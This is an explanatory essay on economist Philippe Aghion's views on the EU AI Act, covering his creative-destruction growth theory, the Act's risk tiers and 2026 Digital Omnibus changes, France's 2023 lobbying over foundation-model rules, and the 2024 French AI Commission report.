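# Philippe Aghion on the EU AI Act and Europe's balance of regulation and innovation

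## Who Aghion is and what the AI Act does

Philippe Aghion is a French economist who studies why economies grow, especially how new firms with new technologies replace old ones. From September 2023 he co-chaired the French AI Commission, a group of experts that advised the French government on artificial intelligence. In the same months, the European Union was finalizing the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Aghion had reason to care about the outcome because he was advising a government that was negotiating the text, and because in his theory growth depends on whether new firms can enter a market. His direct remarks on the Act from 2023 and 2024 appear to be few, so any account of his view relies on texts he signed with others, the French government's actions, and his later statements.

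### Aghion's work

Aghion took his doctorate at Harvard in 1987. He teaches in Paris at the Collège de France, and also holds chairs at the business school INSEAD and at the London School of Economics. On 13 October 2025 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded the economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel. Joel Mokyr of Northwestern University received half, and Aghion and Peter Howitt of Brown University shared the other half "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction". Aghion's work on the French AI Commission's report had ended about a year and a half before the prize.

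The theory goes back to a 1992 article in which Aghion and Howitt built a mathematical model of what happens when a better product enters a market and the companies selling the older one lose out, according to the Irish Examiner's *Nobel economics prize goes to trio for innovation-driven economic growth studies* (2025). Joseph Schumpeter had coined the term "creative destruction" for this process decades earlier. In *Why Is Europe's Economy Falling Short?* (2026), an interview for Project Syndicate, Aghion told Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and fellow laureate, that growth comes from successive generations of entrepreneurs, each building on the work of the last. Entrepreneurs will not pay for research without the prospect of high profits. But once they have succeeded, they tend to use their market power to keep out the next generation, which would displace them in turn. A society therefore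 has to let innovators get rich and also stop them from blocking new competitors.

In a simplified version of the 1992 model, the leading firm earns a profit π each year until someone brings out a better product. If the interest rate is r and better products arrive at an average rate of λ per year, the lead is worth π / (r + λ). With a profit of €10 million, an interest rate of 5% and an arrival rate of 15%, the lead is worth €50 million. If the arrival rate is only 5%, the lead is worth €100 million, so the firm has a strong temptation to hold back rivals. It cannot change λ in the basic model, but established firms sometimes can in practice. A costly rule that they can afford and a start-up cannot is one way to lower it.

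Aghion applies this to Europe. He told Johnson that between 1945 and the late 1980s, income per head in today's eurozone was catching up with that of the United States, largely because Europe was rebuilding its capital and adopting existing technology. Europe then failed to move on to invention at the frontier and got stuck in what he calls "mid-tech, incremental innovation". He blames regulation, but also the lack of a true single market, too little long-term research funding and venture capital, and the absence of a European counterpart to DARPA, the US defence agency that funds risky technology.

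His complaint about rules is also broader than AI. "We need rules, of course. But now we have too many," he said in the interview. His examples were the EU's limit on budget deficits and its restrictions on industrial policy. Later he criticised the French data protection authority for creating obstacles for start-ups. He discussed the AI Act separately and in milder terms, so the general remark should not be read as a verdict on it.

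Aghion is optimistic about AI, at least about its effect on growth. He and the economist Simon Bunel estimated that automating tasks in the production of goods and services could add roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). Daron Acemoglu of MIT had estimated about 0.07 using the same method, which combines the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those that firms can profitably automate, labour's share of income and the savings in labour. Aghion attributes the tenfold gap to different readings of the evidence on those quantities. He thinks AI's help in producing new ideas could add at least another 0.2 points, though he says he and his colleagues have not fully quantified this. If he is anywhere near right, a rule that slows the spread of AI would reduce growth far more than Acemoglu's figures imply.

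Aghion came close to AI policy in September 2023, when Élisabeth Borne, then France's prime minister, announced the French AI Commission with him and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, as its heads. Its members came from culture, business, technology and research. CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »* describes its job as helping to put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution". That is a brief to promote an industry, and Borne had not asked for an opinion on the AI Act. The 25 proposals that the commission handed to the French president on 13 March 2024 were about making France a major player in AI.

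### How the Act sorts AI

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act and describes it as having four levels of risk.

The Act's top risk tier now contains nine practices, which it bans outright. One is social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their conduct or character and treats them worse as a result.

High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for an employer, are legal, but their providers have heavy duties. Before putting such software on the market, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, use data good enough to limit discriminatory results, and make sure the system logs its activity. The provider must also write detailed documentation, inform the employer properly, allow for human oversight, and reach a high standard of accuracy and security. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use, such as hiring, education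 or border control, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a toy.

Below that, some systems only have to meet transparency requirements. Chatbot users, for example, should know they are dealing with a machine. The last level, minimal risk, covers most AI now used in Europe, such as spam filters, and the Act adds no rules for it.

The high-risk duties are mostly *ex ante* controls, which a firm must meet before it may sell its product. The Act also provides for *ex post* control once a product is in use, with authorities watching the market and companies required to report serious incidents. A new firm has to pay for *ex ante* compliance before its product has earned anything, so even a good safety rule can become a barrier to entry.

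These levels sort AI mainly by its use, and a large language model has no single use. The European Commission's original proposal had no chapter on such models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. At the time, people mostly called them "foundation models", meaning large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks; the final text uses "general-purpose AI models". Their providers have duties on transparency and copyright. If a model is so capable or so widely used that it may pose a systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. France tried to soften this part of the Act in the autumn of 2023.

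### The calendar, and the Digital Omnibus

The Act has come into effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed the later ones.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reach a political agreement |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans start to apply |
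| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models start |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules start to apply, and the European Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on "nudification" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material, starts to apply |
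| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in products under EU safety law |

Under the original text, the two sets of high-risk duties would have started in August 2026 and August 2027. The Omnibus delayed the first set by sixteen months and the second by twelve. Lawmakers explained in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. According to European Parliament Research, the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

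Critics of the Act had hoped for more than a delay. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". She is largely right about the maker of the CV software, which will have to do in 2027 nearly everything it would have had to do in 2026. The Omnibus does more for other firms. It narrows the definition of a "safety component", which takes some systems out of the high-risk level, and it moves AI in machinery under the EU's separate machinery law. It also extends some of the relief for small companies, such as simpler documentation, to firms that have just outgrown that category. This last change bears on Aghion's concern with growing firms, although lawmakers justified it by the administrative burden on such firms and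 not by any theory of growth.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has begun to use its powers. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, as Risto Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The high-risk dates had not moved again by then. A draft form for assessing effects on fundamental rights, which the Commission had just put out for comment, still gave 2 December 2027 as the start date. The newest step is the ban on nudification apps, which applies from 2 December 2026, as the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

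### Three kinds of evidence

The best evidence of what Aghion thinks is what he has said in his own name. On the Act, the clearest example is his interview with Johnson, where he said that parts of it may need revising so that it does not keep new firms out. Project Syndicate published the interview on 10 June 2026, a month after negotiators agreed on the Omnibus and six days before the Parliament voted on it, but Aghion did not mention the Omnibus. He was speaking two and a half years after the political agreement on the Act, so the remark does not show what he thought in 2023.

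Texts that Aghion signed with others are weaker evidence of his own views. In October 2024, Aghion, Dewatripont and Tirole (2024) wrote in *Can Europe Create an Innovation Economy?* that Europe had an economic doctrine "under which regulation largely prevails over investment". Aghion can fairly be held to that statement because he signed it, but it is unclear which of the three economists chose the words, and the sentence concerns European policy as a whole. The same caution applies to the French AI Commission's report, which also needed the agreement of a whole panel, and to the *Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* of September 2026. Ana-Maria Stanciuc reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year …* (2026) that the strategy's backers include Margrethe Vestager, formerly the EU's competition commissioner. The strategy sets a target of 15% of the world's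 AI computing capacity by 2030.

French government policy is the weakest evidence of Aghion's views, even for the months when he was advising the government, because governments can ignore their advisers or take a position before the advice comes in. France pressed its case on foundation models in the autumn of 2023, and negotiators settled the Act that December. The French AI Commission did not deliver its report until the following March. Aghion may have spoken to ministers in private before then, but that would need its own source.

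## France's push to soften the rules on foundation models, 2023

In the first half of 2022, while France held the presidency of the Council of the EU, the Council's draft of the AI Act first placed obligations on general-purpose AI systems that might be used for a high-risk purpose (Taylor Wessing, 2023). ChatGPT came out that November. A year later, the French government was leading the resistance to rules on the foundation models behind such products, and Aghion had been advising it for two months.

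### From Parliament's text to the walk-out

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that placed duties on the developer of every foundation model, whatever the model's use or level of risk. At the end of the month more than 150 business leaders protested in an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission, the European Council* (2023). They warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and of innovative companies leaving Europe. They accepted safety tests before release and labels on AI-made content, but objected to fixing the details in a statute. They wanted the law to state broad principles and a body of experts to work out the rest. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg who thought the Act was too cautious, told Fortune that companies like Google had enough lawyers to cope and that start-ups would bear the burden.

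On 24 October the negotiators seemed close to a compromise, a tiered system with the strictest duties only for the most powerful models. Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to all foundation models. Spain, which now held the Council presidency, put the tiered system into a draft on 5 November. Every developer would have to document what its model could and could not do, and show that it respected copyright. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public EU database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits.

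The talks broke down on Friday 10 November, when Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting after France, Germany and Italy had turned against binding rules for foundation models. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who left. A few days later, he recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would then have given the Act a 10% chance at best.

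The reversal came even though the heaviest duties in the Spanish draft would have fallen mainly on American companies. Fortune (2023) linked the French and German governments' motives to two start-ups that hoped to catch up with those companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral had been founded only in April and had 22 employees, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. President Emmanuel Macron still hosted its people for dinner at the Élysée. Stanislas Polu, whose start-up Dust was also represented, marvelled afterwards that the state had made an announcement based on something he had said a week earlier. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022. While in office, he had called for more regulation of AI, even if that meant Europe's rules would differ from America's.

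### Regulating uses and not the technology

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued against regulating models in a statement that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November. Mensch argued that a model is an engine with no use of its own, much like the programming language C. People can write malware in C, and the law bans the malware without regulating the language. According to HyScaler's *Empower Ambitions* (2023), a technology vendor's blog post, Macron told researchers on 17 November that AI regulation needed a global approach so that it would not hold back European companies.

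The next day Italy, France and Germany circulated an informal negotiating document, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications "rather than in the technology itself", so the Act should regulate general-purpose systems with specific uses. For the foundation models underlying those systems, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

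The mandatory part was a model card, the developer's description of how a model works, what it can do and where it fails. A card might give the model's size, its intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Other companies could report a developer to this body, which would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and failed to correct this, the EU could create penalties, but only after analysing the failures and assessing the impact. The governments also rejected any two-tier approach, which was the core of the Spanish draft.

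A Parliament official called the document "a declaration of war", according to a Euractiv report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023). In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement. He overstated his case when he wrote that there would be no external check at all, since the governments had said that the governance body "could" look at the model cards, though they did not promise that it would.

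Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) and eleven other AI specialists published a more substantial reply, *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, in Le Monde on 27 November. One company trains a foundation model, and others adapt it for use in cars, hospitals or farming. They argued that if the law bound only the companies that adapt the model, those companies would alone be responsible for the unreliability of something they did not make.

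A small firm might build CV-sorting software on a model it has bought. The Act requires the firm to limit discriminatory results. If the model has a bias from its training data, the firm can test for it, filter the output or change supplier, but it usually cannot correct the original training. The firm might learn of the flaw from a model card, but the card would not oblige the developer to fix it. Bareis likewise expected the proposal to move compliance and liability costs onto thousands of small firms, public agencies and other users.

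Mensch's comparison with C is weak on this point, because a programming language has no learned prejudices to pass on to the programs people write with it. The specialists' argument is a good reason to make developers test and document their models. It is less help in deciding how heavy those duties should be, or whether they should grow with a model's power. O still objects to tying them to power. In May 2026 he told a parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2026) that it makes no sense to regulate a model for its power when the same power may be used to study clouds or to build products for children. He said Mistral could handle the paperwork, but small AI firms would struggle with it.

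Each side could thus claim to defend small firms, since Mistral was a newcomer among model developers and many of the companies that would build on such models were newcomers in their own markets. Bengio and colleagues also predicted that compliance would give European developers a label of trust, and with it a competitive advantage, but they offered no evidence for this prediction.

Thierry Breton, the French European commissioner for the internal market, attacked the lobbying. The Act was largely his project. In late November, HyScaler reports, he told start-ups and investors in Marseille that Mistral was defending its own business and not the public interest. He contrasted it with Kyutai, a new Paris laboratory that he praised for serving the public good. A lobbyist for another French technology firm objected that Mistral's work was just as open to the public as Kyutai's. Breton had a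 point about Mistral's motives, but he did not answer the argument about uses and technology, which could be sound even if Mistral had a selfish reason for making it.

### What France won and lost

On 19 November the European Commission had proposed a compromise that kept two tiers but adopted the three governments' idea of model cards and added codes of practice. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that negotiators had provisional terms on models by early Thursday 7 December. They settled the rest of the Act by the end of the week.

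Macron was unhappy with the agreement. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023) quotes him in Toulouse on 11 December, warning that Europe might regulate "things that we no longer produce or invent". But his digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had said the agreement would preserve Europe's ability to develop its own AI, according to IRIS's *Will the AI Act help or hinder Europe's catch-up?* (2023).

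France resisted the text until the member states voted on 2 February 2024. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that Germany's decision that week to support it had tipped the balance against France. According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), France gave way on its last two objections, that the duty to disclose training data was too broad and the threshold for systemic risk too low. cur.at reported that France agreed "with strict conditions", including protection for trade secrets and a review of the threshold. These conditions concerned how the EU would apply the Act, and ANSA's *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (2024) described France's doubts as postponed to the implementation phase.

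| | Three-country paper, November 2023 | The Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | A model card under a code of conduct | Legal duties (Article 53): technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| The most powerful models | No separate tier | Further legal duties (Article 55): testing, assessing and reducing systemic risk, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity. The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ training operations |
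| Open-source models | No special treatment | Exempt from the first two duties of Article 53, unless they pose a systemic risk |
| Fines | None at first; possible later, after repeated breaches and an impact assessment | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026 |
| Role of codes | The main instrument | A voluntary way to show compliance with the legal duties |

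By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (a value adjusted during training) for each token (a fragment of text) it learns from. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters, so it would have needed some 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, far more than any developer was using. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach it with about 17 trillion. The upper tier therefore didn't cover Mistral's existing model, but it might cover those the company hoped to build next, which would explain why France wanted a higher threshold. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory counted GPT-4 as the only model above the threshold, but leading developers have long since passed it.

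Observers disagree about who prevailed, and the answer depends largely on the starting point. Corporate Europe Observatory judged the joint front of the three governments "largely successful", while GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* describes the French attempt to water down the Act as a failure. The final duties on ordinary models are light compared with Parliament's position of June 2023. The November campaign does not explain all of this, because Parliament had already given up uniform rules on 24 October, more than two weeks before the walk-out. France lost on the principle when the outcome is compared with what the three governments asked for, since the Act regulates models as such, in two tiers and with fines.

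France got some useful concessions. The documentation duty resembles the model card, and the Act kept codes of practice in a supporting role. The open-source exemption, which the economist Rémi Bourgeot called "fairly broad" in the IRIS interview, suited Mistral, which had released its first model openly. Developers also had a year between the start of their duties and the first possible fines, although the Act fixed that date in advance and did not make fines conditional on repeated breaches. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Corporate Europe Observatory cites the remark as proof of successful lobbying, but the remark also suggests that the rules threatened Mistral less than the campaign had implied.

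### Aghion's part

Aghion is connected to this campaign mainly through the people he worked with on the French AI Commission. Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023) named its fifteen members on 19 September 2023. Four had ties to companies that develop foundation models: Mensch and O to Mistral, Yann LeCun to Meta and Joëlle Barral to Google. Bernard Charlès ran the software company Dassault Systèmes. Other members included public-sector researchers, a law professor and a trade unionist.

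The announcement describes O only as a consultant and former minister. At the 2026 inquiry, the chair stated that O had been a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral since April 2023 and its public-affairs adviser until February 2024. He therefore advised both the government and the company while the government was negotiating rules for that company. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government. PYMNTS reported that Barrot rejected the accusations of a conflict of interest, saying that it was for the authority to rule out such conflicts and that the government had listened to everyone and followed the general interest.

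Anne Bouverot, Aghion's co-chair, signed the executives' open letter as chairwoman of Cellnex and Technicolor Creative Studios. So did Mensch, O, LeCun, Charlès, Gilles Babinet of the national digital council and Luc Julia, Renault's chief scientific officer. Seven of the fifteen people Borne appointed had therefore publicly opposed Parliament's text nearly three months before their appointment. Aghion's name is not on the list. Little can be inferred from this, since most of the signatories were business leaders, though a few professors did sign.

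When Borne launched the group, Aghion said it would study how AI affects jobs, growth and inequality, and how France could close the investment gap with the United States and China. He did not mention the Act. None of the accounts of the November dispute cited above quotes him on the three-country paper. In March 2024 a deputy asked the two chairs about the Act. Bouverot answered, and Aghion, who spoke after her, turned to other questions (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024).

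Aghion's post as an adviser is not evidence of his own view, and the government itself was divided. According to cur.at, the economy ministry was critical of the Act, but the culture ministry opposed that position because it wanted to protect authors and other rights holders, and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for law enforcement.

Aghion's panel, the Artificial Intelligence Commission, departed from the French negotiating line on at least one point. In February 2024 France still considered the duty to disclose training data too broad. In March the panel's report, *Our AI* (2024), recommended enforcing that duty, though in the simplest possible way.

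## What Aghion said about regulation in 2024

The French AI Commission submitted its report on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament voted to adopt the AI Act. By then the commission could influence only how France would apply the Act. That spring Aghion talked mostly about public investment, jobs, competition and French rules on health data, and said very little about the Act.

### The report of March 2024

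The Artificial Intelligence Commission mentioned the Act once in its report's executive summary, where it supported the Act's transparency requirement for training data as a way to protect copyright. EU law lets rights holders opt out of having their works used to train commercial models, but a novelist who has opted out can hardly tell whether a developer ignored her choice unless the developer discloses its training data. The Commission wanted common standards for publishing this information and enforcing the opt-out. Anne Bouverot, Aghion's co-chair, later told Parliament that some developers might still evade the rules. She also proposed a platform where rights holders could negotiate payment with AI companies, collectively if they wished.

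The panel counted "late regulation" among the mistakes that France and Europe had made over the past two decades. The full English text, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), uses the phrase "belated regulation", which makes it clearer that the complaint was about rules coming too slowly, not about regulation in general. Bouverot made the same point when she said that people had recognised some risks of social networks too late and should not repeat this with AI. Three months earlier, Macron had raised nearly the opposite worry, about Europe regulating things it no longer made.

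The panel also wanted a coalition of like-minded countries to found a World AI Organization. Governments, companies and civil society would run it together, and it would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. Binding standards would be much firmer than the codes of conduct the French government proposed for foundation models in November 2023, though the summary does not explain who would enforce the standards or how they would fit with the AI Act. People who wanted lighter European rules could also support the idea, as Macron's call for a global approach had shown.

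The members gave the report their "general approval", and the panel called its recommendations "a majority consensus", so any member, including a chair, may have disagreed with a particular line. But Aghion presented the report to Parliament and defended it, so it is fair to treat its general direction as his view.

The panel gave three reasons for France's weak innovation: the public engages too little with the technology, the French avoid risk and unproven business models, and bureaucracy hinders work, above all in public research. It did not list EU rules on AI as a reason. The rules it wanted to reduce were mostly French administrative ones. It proposed an "AI exception" for public researchers, with commitments on how fast the administration answers their requests. It also proposed simpler procedures for companies building computing centres and easier access to health data for medical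 researchers.

The panel did criticise the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR protects people as individuals, while the benefits of using data for AI are mainly collective. The panel thought this mismatch had favoured the digital giants, which alone have hundreds of millions of users supplying them with data. It wanted new ways of managing data jointly, without weakening individual protection. This criticism comes close to Aghion's own concern that rules can protect incumbents, but the summary has no concrete proposal for changing the GDPR.

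### Warnings of grave risk

A counter-report accused the panel of dismissing expert warnings of grave risk without argument. That is a fair description of the executive summary, which addresses the warnings in one sentence, saying that today's AI systems will not end humanity, "contrary to the horror scenarios put forward by some". The summary gives no reason for this and does not name anyone the panel disagreed with.

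The sentence is also a poor answer to the warnings, which are mostly about future systems. The panel itself expected rapid progress. Later in the summary, it predicted that models would gradually become able to reason and understand the physical world, and that robotics would advance. Anyone who expects this needs a separate argument that the later systems will be safe. The full report covers the subject at more length, with about three of its more than 120 pages on whether to be afraid of AI and two on whether to prepare for AI smarter than humans.

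The panel also considered the risks of AI, and listed stereotypes, leaks of confidential information, cyberattacks and disinformation. It wanted France to build up its capacity to evaluate AI systems, which would be useful whatever one thinks of the worst scenarios. In the Act, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models. The panel used the term too, but its main example was the concentration of technology in the hands of a few countries, companies or individuals.

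### Public money as the main remedy

The panel's main proposal was to spend €5 billion of public money a year for five years. France had previously committed about €3 billion over eight years, or €375 million a year, so the plan would have increased annual spending more than thirteenfold.

Aghion defended the sum at a parliamentary hearing on 26 March 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's minutes. He said it came to 0.3% of public spending, which was going to grow by more than €200 billion over five years anyway. He argued that France would have to choose which spending should grow faster, but would not have to cut much. If annual spending does rise by €200 billion, the plan would take up one fortieth of the increase.

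Aghion cited Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, for the idea that governments should treat investment differently from running costs. Investing in AI would bring growth, which would later help to repay the public debt. Judging by electricity and earlier information technology, Aghion thought AI might raise annual growth by about one percentage point for ten years, but he did not consider these gains automatic. To achieve them, France would have to reform education, competition policy and the labour market, among other things. He did not list AI regulation as either an obstacle or a condition.

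Alexandre Sabatou, a deputy, doubted that €25 billion could do much against the American giants when OpenAI alone was worth more than €100 billion. Aghion replied that the state should not pay for everything. The plan included a €10 billion fund, with €3 billion from the state and €7 billion from private investors. Most of the private money would have to come from large companies, because France lacks the pension funds that invest in American firms. He compared the arrangement to how France had built its railways.

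This is in tension with his theory of growth, because the fund would have relied on large established firms to pay for newcomers that might displace them. The fund was also meant to help existing companies adopt AI, and they would probably have been more willing to pay for that. Aghion said that public investment should preserve competition and open source, but he did not explain how the fund would choose between backing newcomers and helping existing companies.

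He also addressed the fear that AI would destroy jobs, a common reason for wanting to restrict it. The panel had studied a large sample of French firms from INSEE, the national statistics office. After three or four years, firms that had adopted AI had created more jobs than they had cut, although those using it for administration or marketing tended to lose jobs in those functions. Aghion argued that AI made the adopters more productive and competitive, so they grew. That is plausible, but adopters may take business from rivals that then lay people off, so the finding does not settle the effect on the whole economy. Growing firms may also simply be more likely to buy AI. For the jobs at risk, Aghion recommended training and a labour market more like Denmark's, which combines flexible employment with support for people between jobs. He did not propose limits on what employers may automate.

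### The questions about the AI Act

Members of Parliament gave the two chairs several chances to talk about AI regulation. Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who presided over the hearing, asked at the start whether regulation should apply to the technology or to its uses, a question France had fought over in the autumn. According to the minutes, neither chair answered directly.

Later Aghion praised open-source models, partly because they make it easier for new firms to enter the market. Senator Sylvie Vermeillet then asked what legal framework open source would have under the AI Act, but the minutes contain no answer to her either. In the same round, Sabatou asked what the chairs thought of applying the Act in France. Since they were calling for simpler administration, he asked whether the Act risked constraining what France could do.

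Bouverot replied that the Act had been adopted and that people should now work on applying it as sensibly and simply as possible. (The Council still had to hold its final vote, in May, but the outcome was not in much doubt.) She said those applying the Act would need to understand the technology, and so would have to talk to researchers and companies, and that regulators needed the support of independent public research. She did not say whether she thought the Act was a good law, though the year before she had signed the executives' letter against Parliament's version.

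Aghion spoke next, about retraining, mathematics teaching and AI's use of water and energy. He ended by appealing to all parties to treat AI as a national cause, as they treat defence.

His silence on the Act is weak evidence of what he thought of it. The members asked their questions in batches and the chairs shared out the answers, so he may have felt that Bouverot had already dealt with this one. He had an equally good opportunity to call the Act a serious threat to French growth or to defend it.

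### Health data and the CNIL

At the hearing, Aghion backed Bouverot's proposal to change the rules on health data. She said that researchers and companies needed prior authorisation to use this data for research or for developing treatments. She proposed dropping this requirement, making users of the data responsible for following the rules, and checking them afterwards. Aghion said that the GDPR relies largely on *ex post* control, while the CNIL, the French data protection authority, still works *ex ante*. He wanted to strengthen the CNIL's role and move towards *ex post* control, especially in health, where he thought France had the data, researchers and doctors to be the best.

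The panel's written proposal was more cautious and would abolish only "certain" prior authorisations. The CNIL would get more resources, answer faster and have innovation added to its mandate, and the government would revise the membership of its board.

For example, a start-up that wants to train a model on hospital records to detect heart failure early might spend €100,000 a month on salaries and rent. If it had to wait four months for authorisation, it would spend €400,000 before looking at any records. A large software company could give its staff other work in the meantime. Under *ex post* control, the start-up would secure the data, document its work and begin at once, and the CNIL could inspect it later and penalise it if it had broken the rules. Patients might also get a useful tool four months sooner.

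The case for prior control depends on what it prevents. If a hundred such projects apply in a year, waiting costs them €40 million in total. If the review stops two harmful projects that later checks would have caught too late, it is worth that cost only if each would have done more than €20 million of damage. If it stops ten, the figure falls to €4 million. Neither Aghion nor Bouverot told the hearing the two most important quantities, which are how long applicants wait and how many bad projects the CNIL turns away.

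Health data is also hard to protect through *ex post* control. After a leak, no fine can make a diagnosis secret again, and a start-up may go bankrupt before it pays. Senator Sonia de La Provôté thought the report treated protection as a brake on innovation, and argued that protection would slow innovation less if France dealt with the ethical and legal questions early. The panel's own proposal for faster answers might solve much of the problem. Cutting the wait from four months to one would reduce the cost in the example from €40 million to €10 million, and the CNIL would still see each project before it started.

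Aghion's criticism of the CNIL in the 2026 interview with Johnson suggests that he had not changed his mind.

His argument about health data applies only partly to the AI Act. The start-up in the example has to wait for a public authority's permission, which the Act does not usually require. The maker of CV-sorting software, for instance, can assess its own compliance and then start selling, so it bears costs in advance but does not have to wait for a regulator. The heart-failure software would often need an outside assessment as well, because EU law would treat it as a medical device. Aghion's objection to prior authorisation, which he did not direct at either kind of software in 2024, therefore applies better to the medical software than to the CV software.

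### The article of October 2024

In October 2024 Aghion returned to European regulation in an article with Mathias Dewatripont of the Université libre de Bruxelles and Jean Tirole of the Toulouse School of Economics, who won the 2014 Nobel prize in economics. They called the EU a "regulatory giant, but a budgetary dwarf". The EU's budget is only about 1% of its members' combined income, so it can pass a law for 27 countries much more easily than it can finance research on an American scale.

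The three economists' complaint that regulation prevails over investment is about the balance between the two, so investment matters as much to their argument as regulation. The EU could address the complaint by spending more on research without repealing any rules, or by regulating less. The phrase alone does not show which rules, if any, the economists would have given up. It is consistent with what Aghion had told the French Parliament in March, when he asked for €25 billion and one change to the control of health data. The three economists did not name the AI Act, which had entered into force two months before their article came out.

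## Competition, market entry and the case for revising the AI Act

Aghion wants stricter rules for dominant technology companies and lighter ones for newcomers. Both positions come from his research on how competition affects innovation, most of which he did well before the EU proposed the AI Act.

### Why competition can help or hurt innovation

On 13 September 2023, six days before Borne launched the French AI Commission, Aghion spoke at a panel on antitrust law in Paris. According to Analysis Group's *How Far Should the Scope of Antitrust Be Extended* (2023), he said that competition pushes leading companies to innovate to stay ahead, an effect he calls "escape competition". Firms far behind the technological frontier give up instead. Innovation therefore rises with competition up to a point and then falls, in an inverted U.

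A simplified version of a model that Aghion and four co-authors published in 2005 explains the curve. Suppose two firms share a market. The one that is a step ahead earns €10 million a year and the other earns nothing. If they are level, each earns €4 million when competition is gentle and €1 million when it is fierce. Under gentle competition, a level firm gains €6 million a year by pulling ahead, and a firm that is behind gains €4 million by catching up. Under fierce competition, the gain from pulling ahead rises to €9 million and the gain from catching up drops to €1 million.

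The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how many markets have evenly matched rivals. Where competition is weak, evenly matched firms feel little pressure to innovate, so most markets stay evenly matched and slightly more competition speeds up innovation. Where competition is fierce, one firm soon gets ahead. Most markets then have a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition slows innovation. Aghion and his co-authors found this pattern when they compared patents and profit margins across British industries from 1973 to 1994.

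European developers of foundation models are mostly laggards, so the economic model does not simply support more competition in their case. They need the profit from catching up to justify the investment, and a fixed compliance cost reduces that profit. In the fiercely competitive market described above, a rule that costs each firm €500,000 a year would halve the laggard's gain from catching up but take only a twentieth of the leader's profit.

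### The antitrust panel of September 2023

Aghion told the panel that Google, Amazon and Walmart had first raised American productivity and later held back innovation and discouraged newcomers. He thought American competition policy had failed to deal with this. He wanted authorities to consider long-run effects on technology as well as prices and market shares. When reviewing a merger, for example, they should ask how it would affect future innovation and the chances of new rivals. He mentioned the train makers Alstom and Siemens, whose merger the European Commission had blocked in 2019.

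He also wanted to move competition policy towards *ex post* control, or at least to make *ex ante* control more flexible. EU law generally forbids state aid that distorts competition unless the European Commission approves it. Aghion would not prohibit aid in principle, but would have the authorities intervene if it turned out to have reduced competition.

Olivier Guersent, who then headed the European Commission's competition department, disagreed. He said that controlling mergers and aid afterwards would be complex and possibly costly, and that preventing problems was worth some mistakes. He also considered the existing controls flexible. A government may give aid where the market has failed, but no more than the problem requires, and in practice the amounts were generous.

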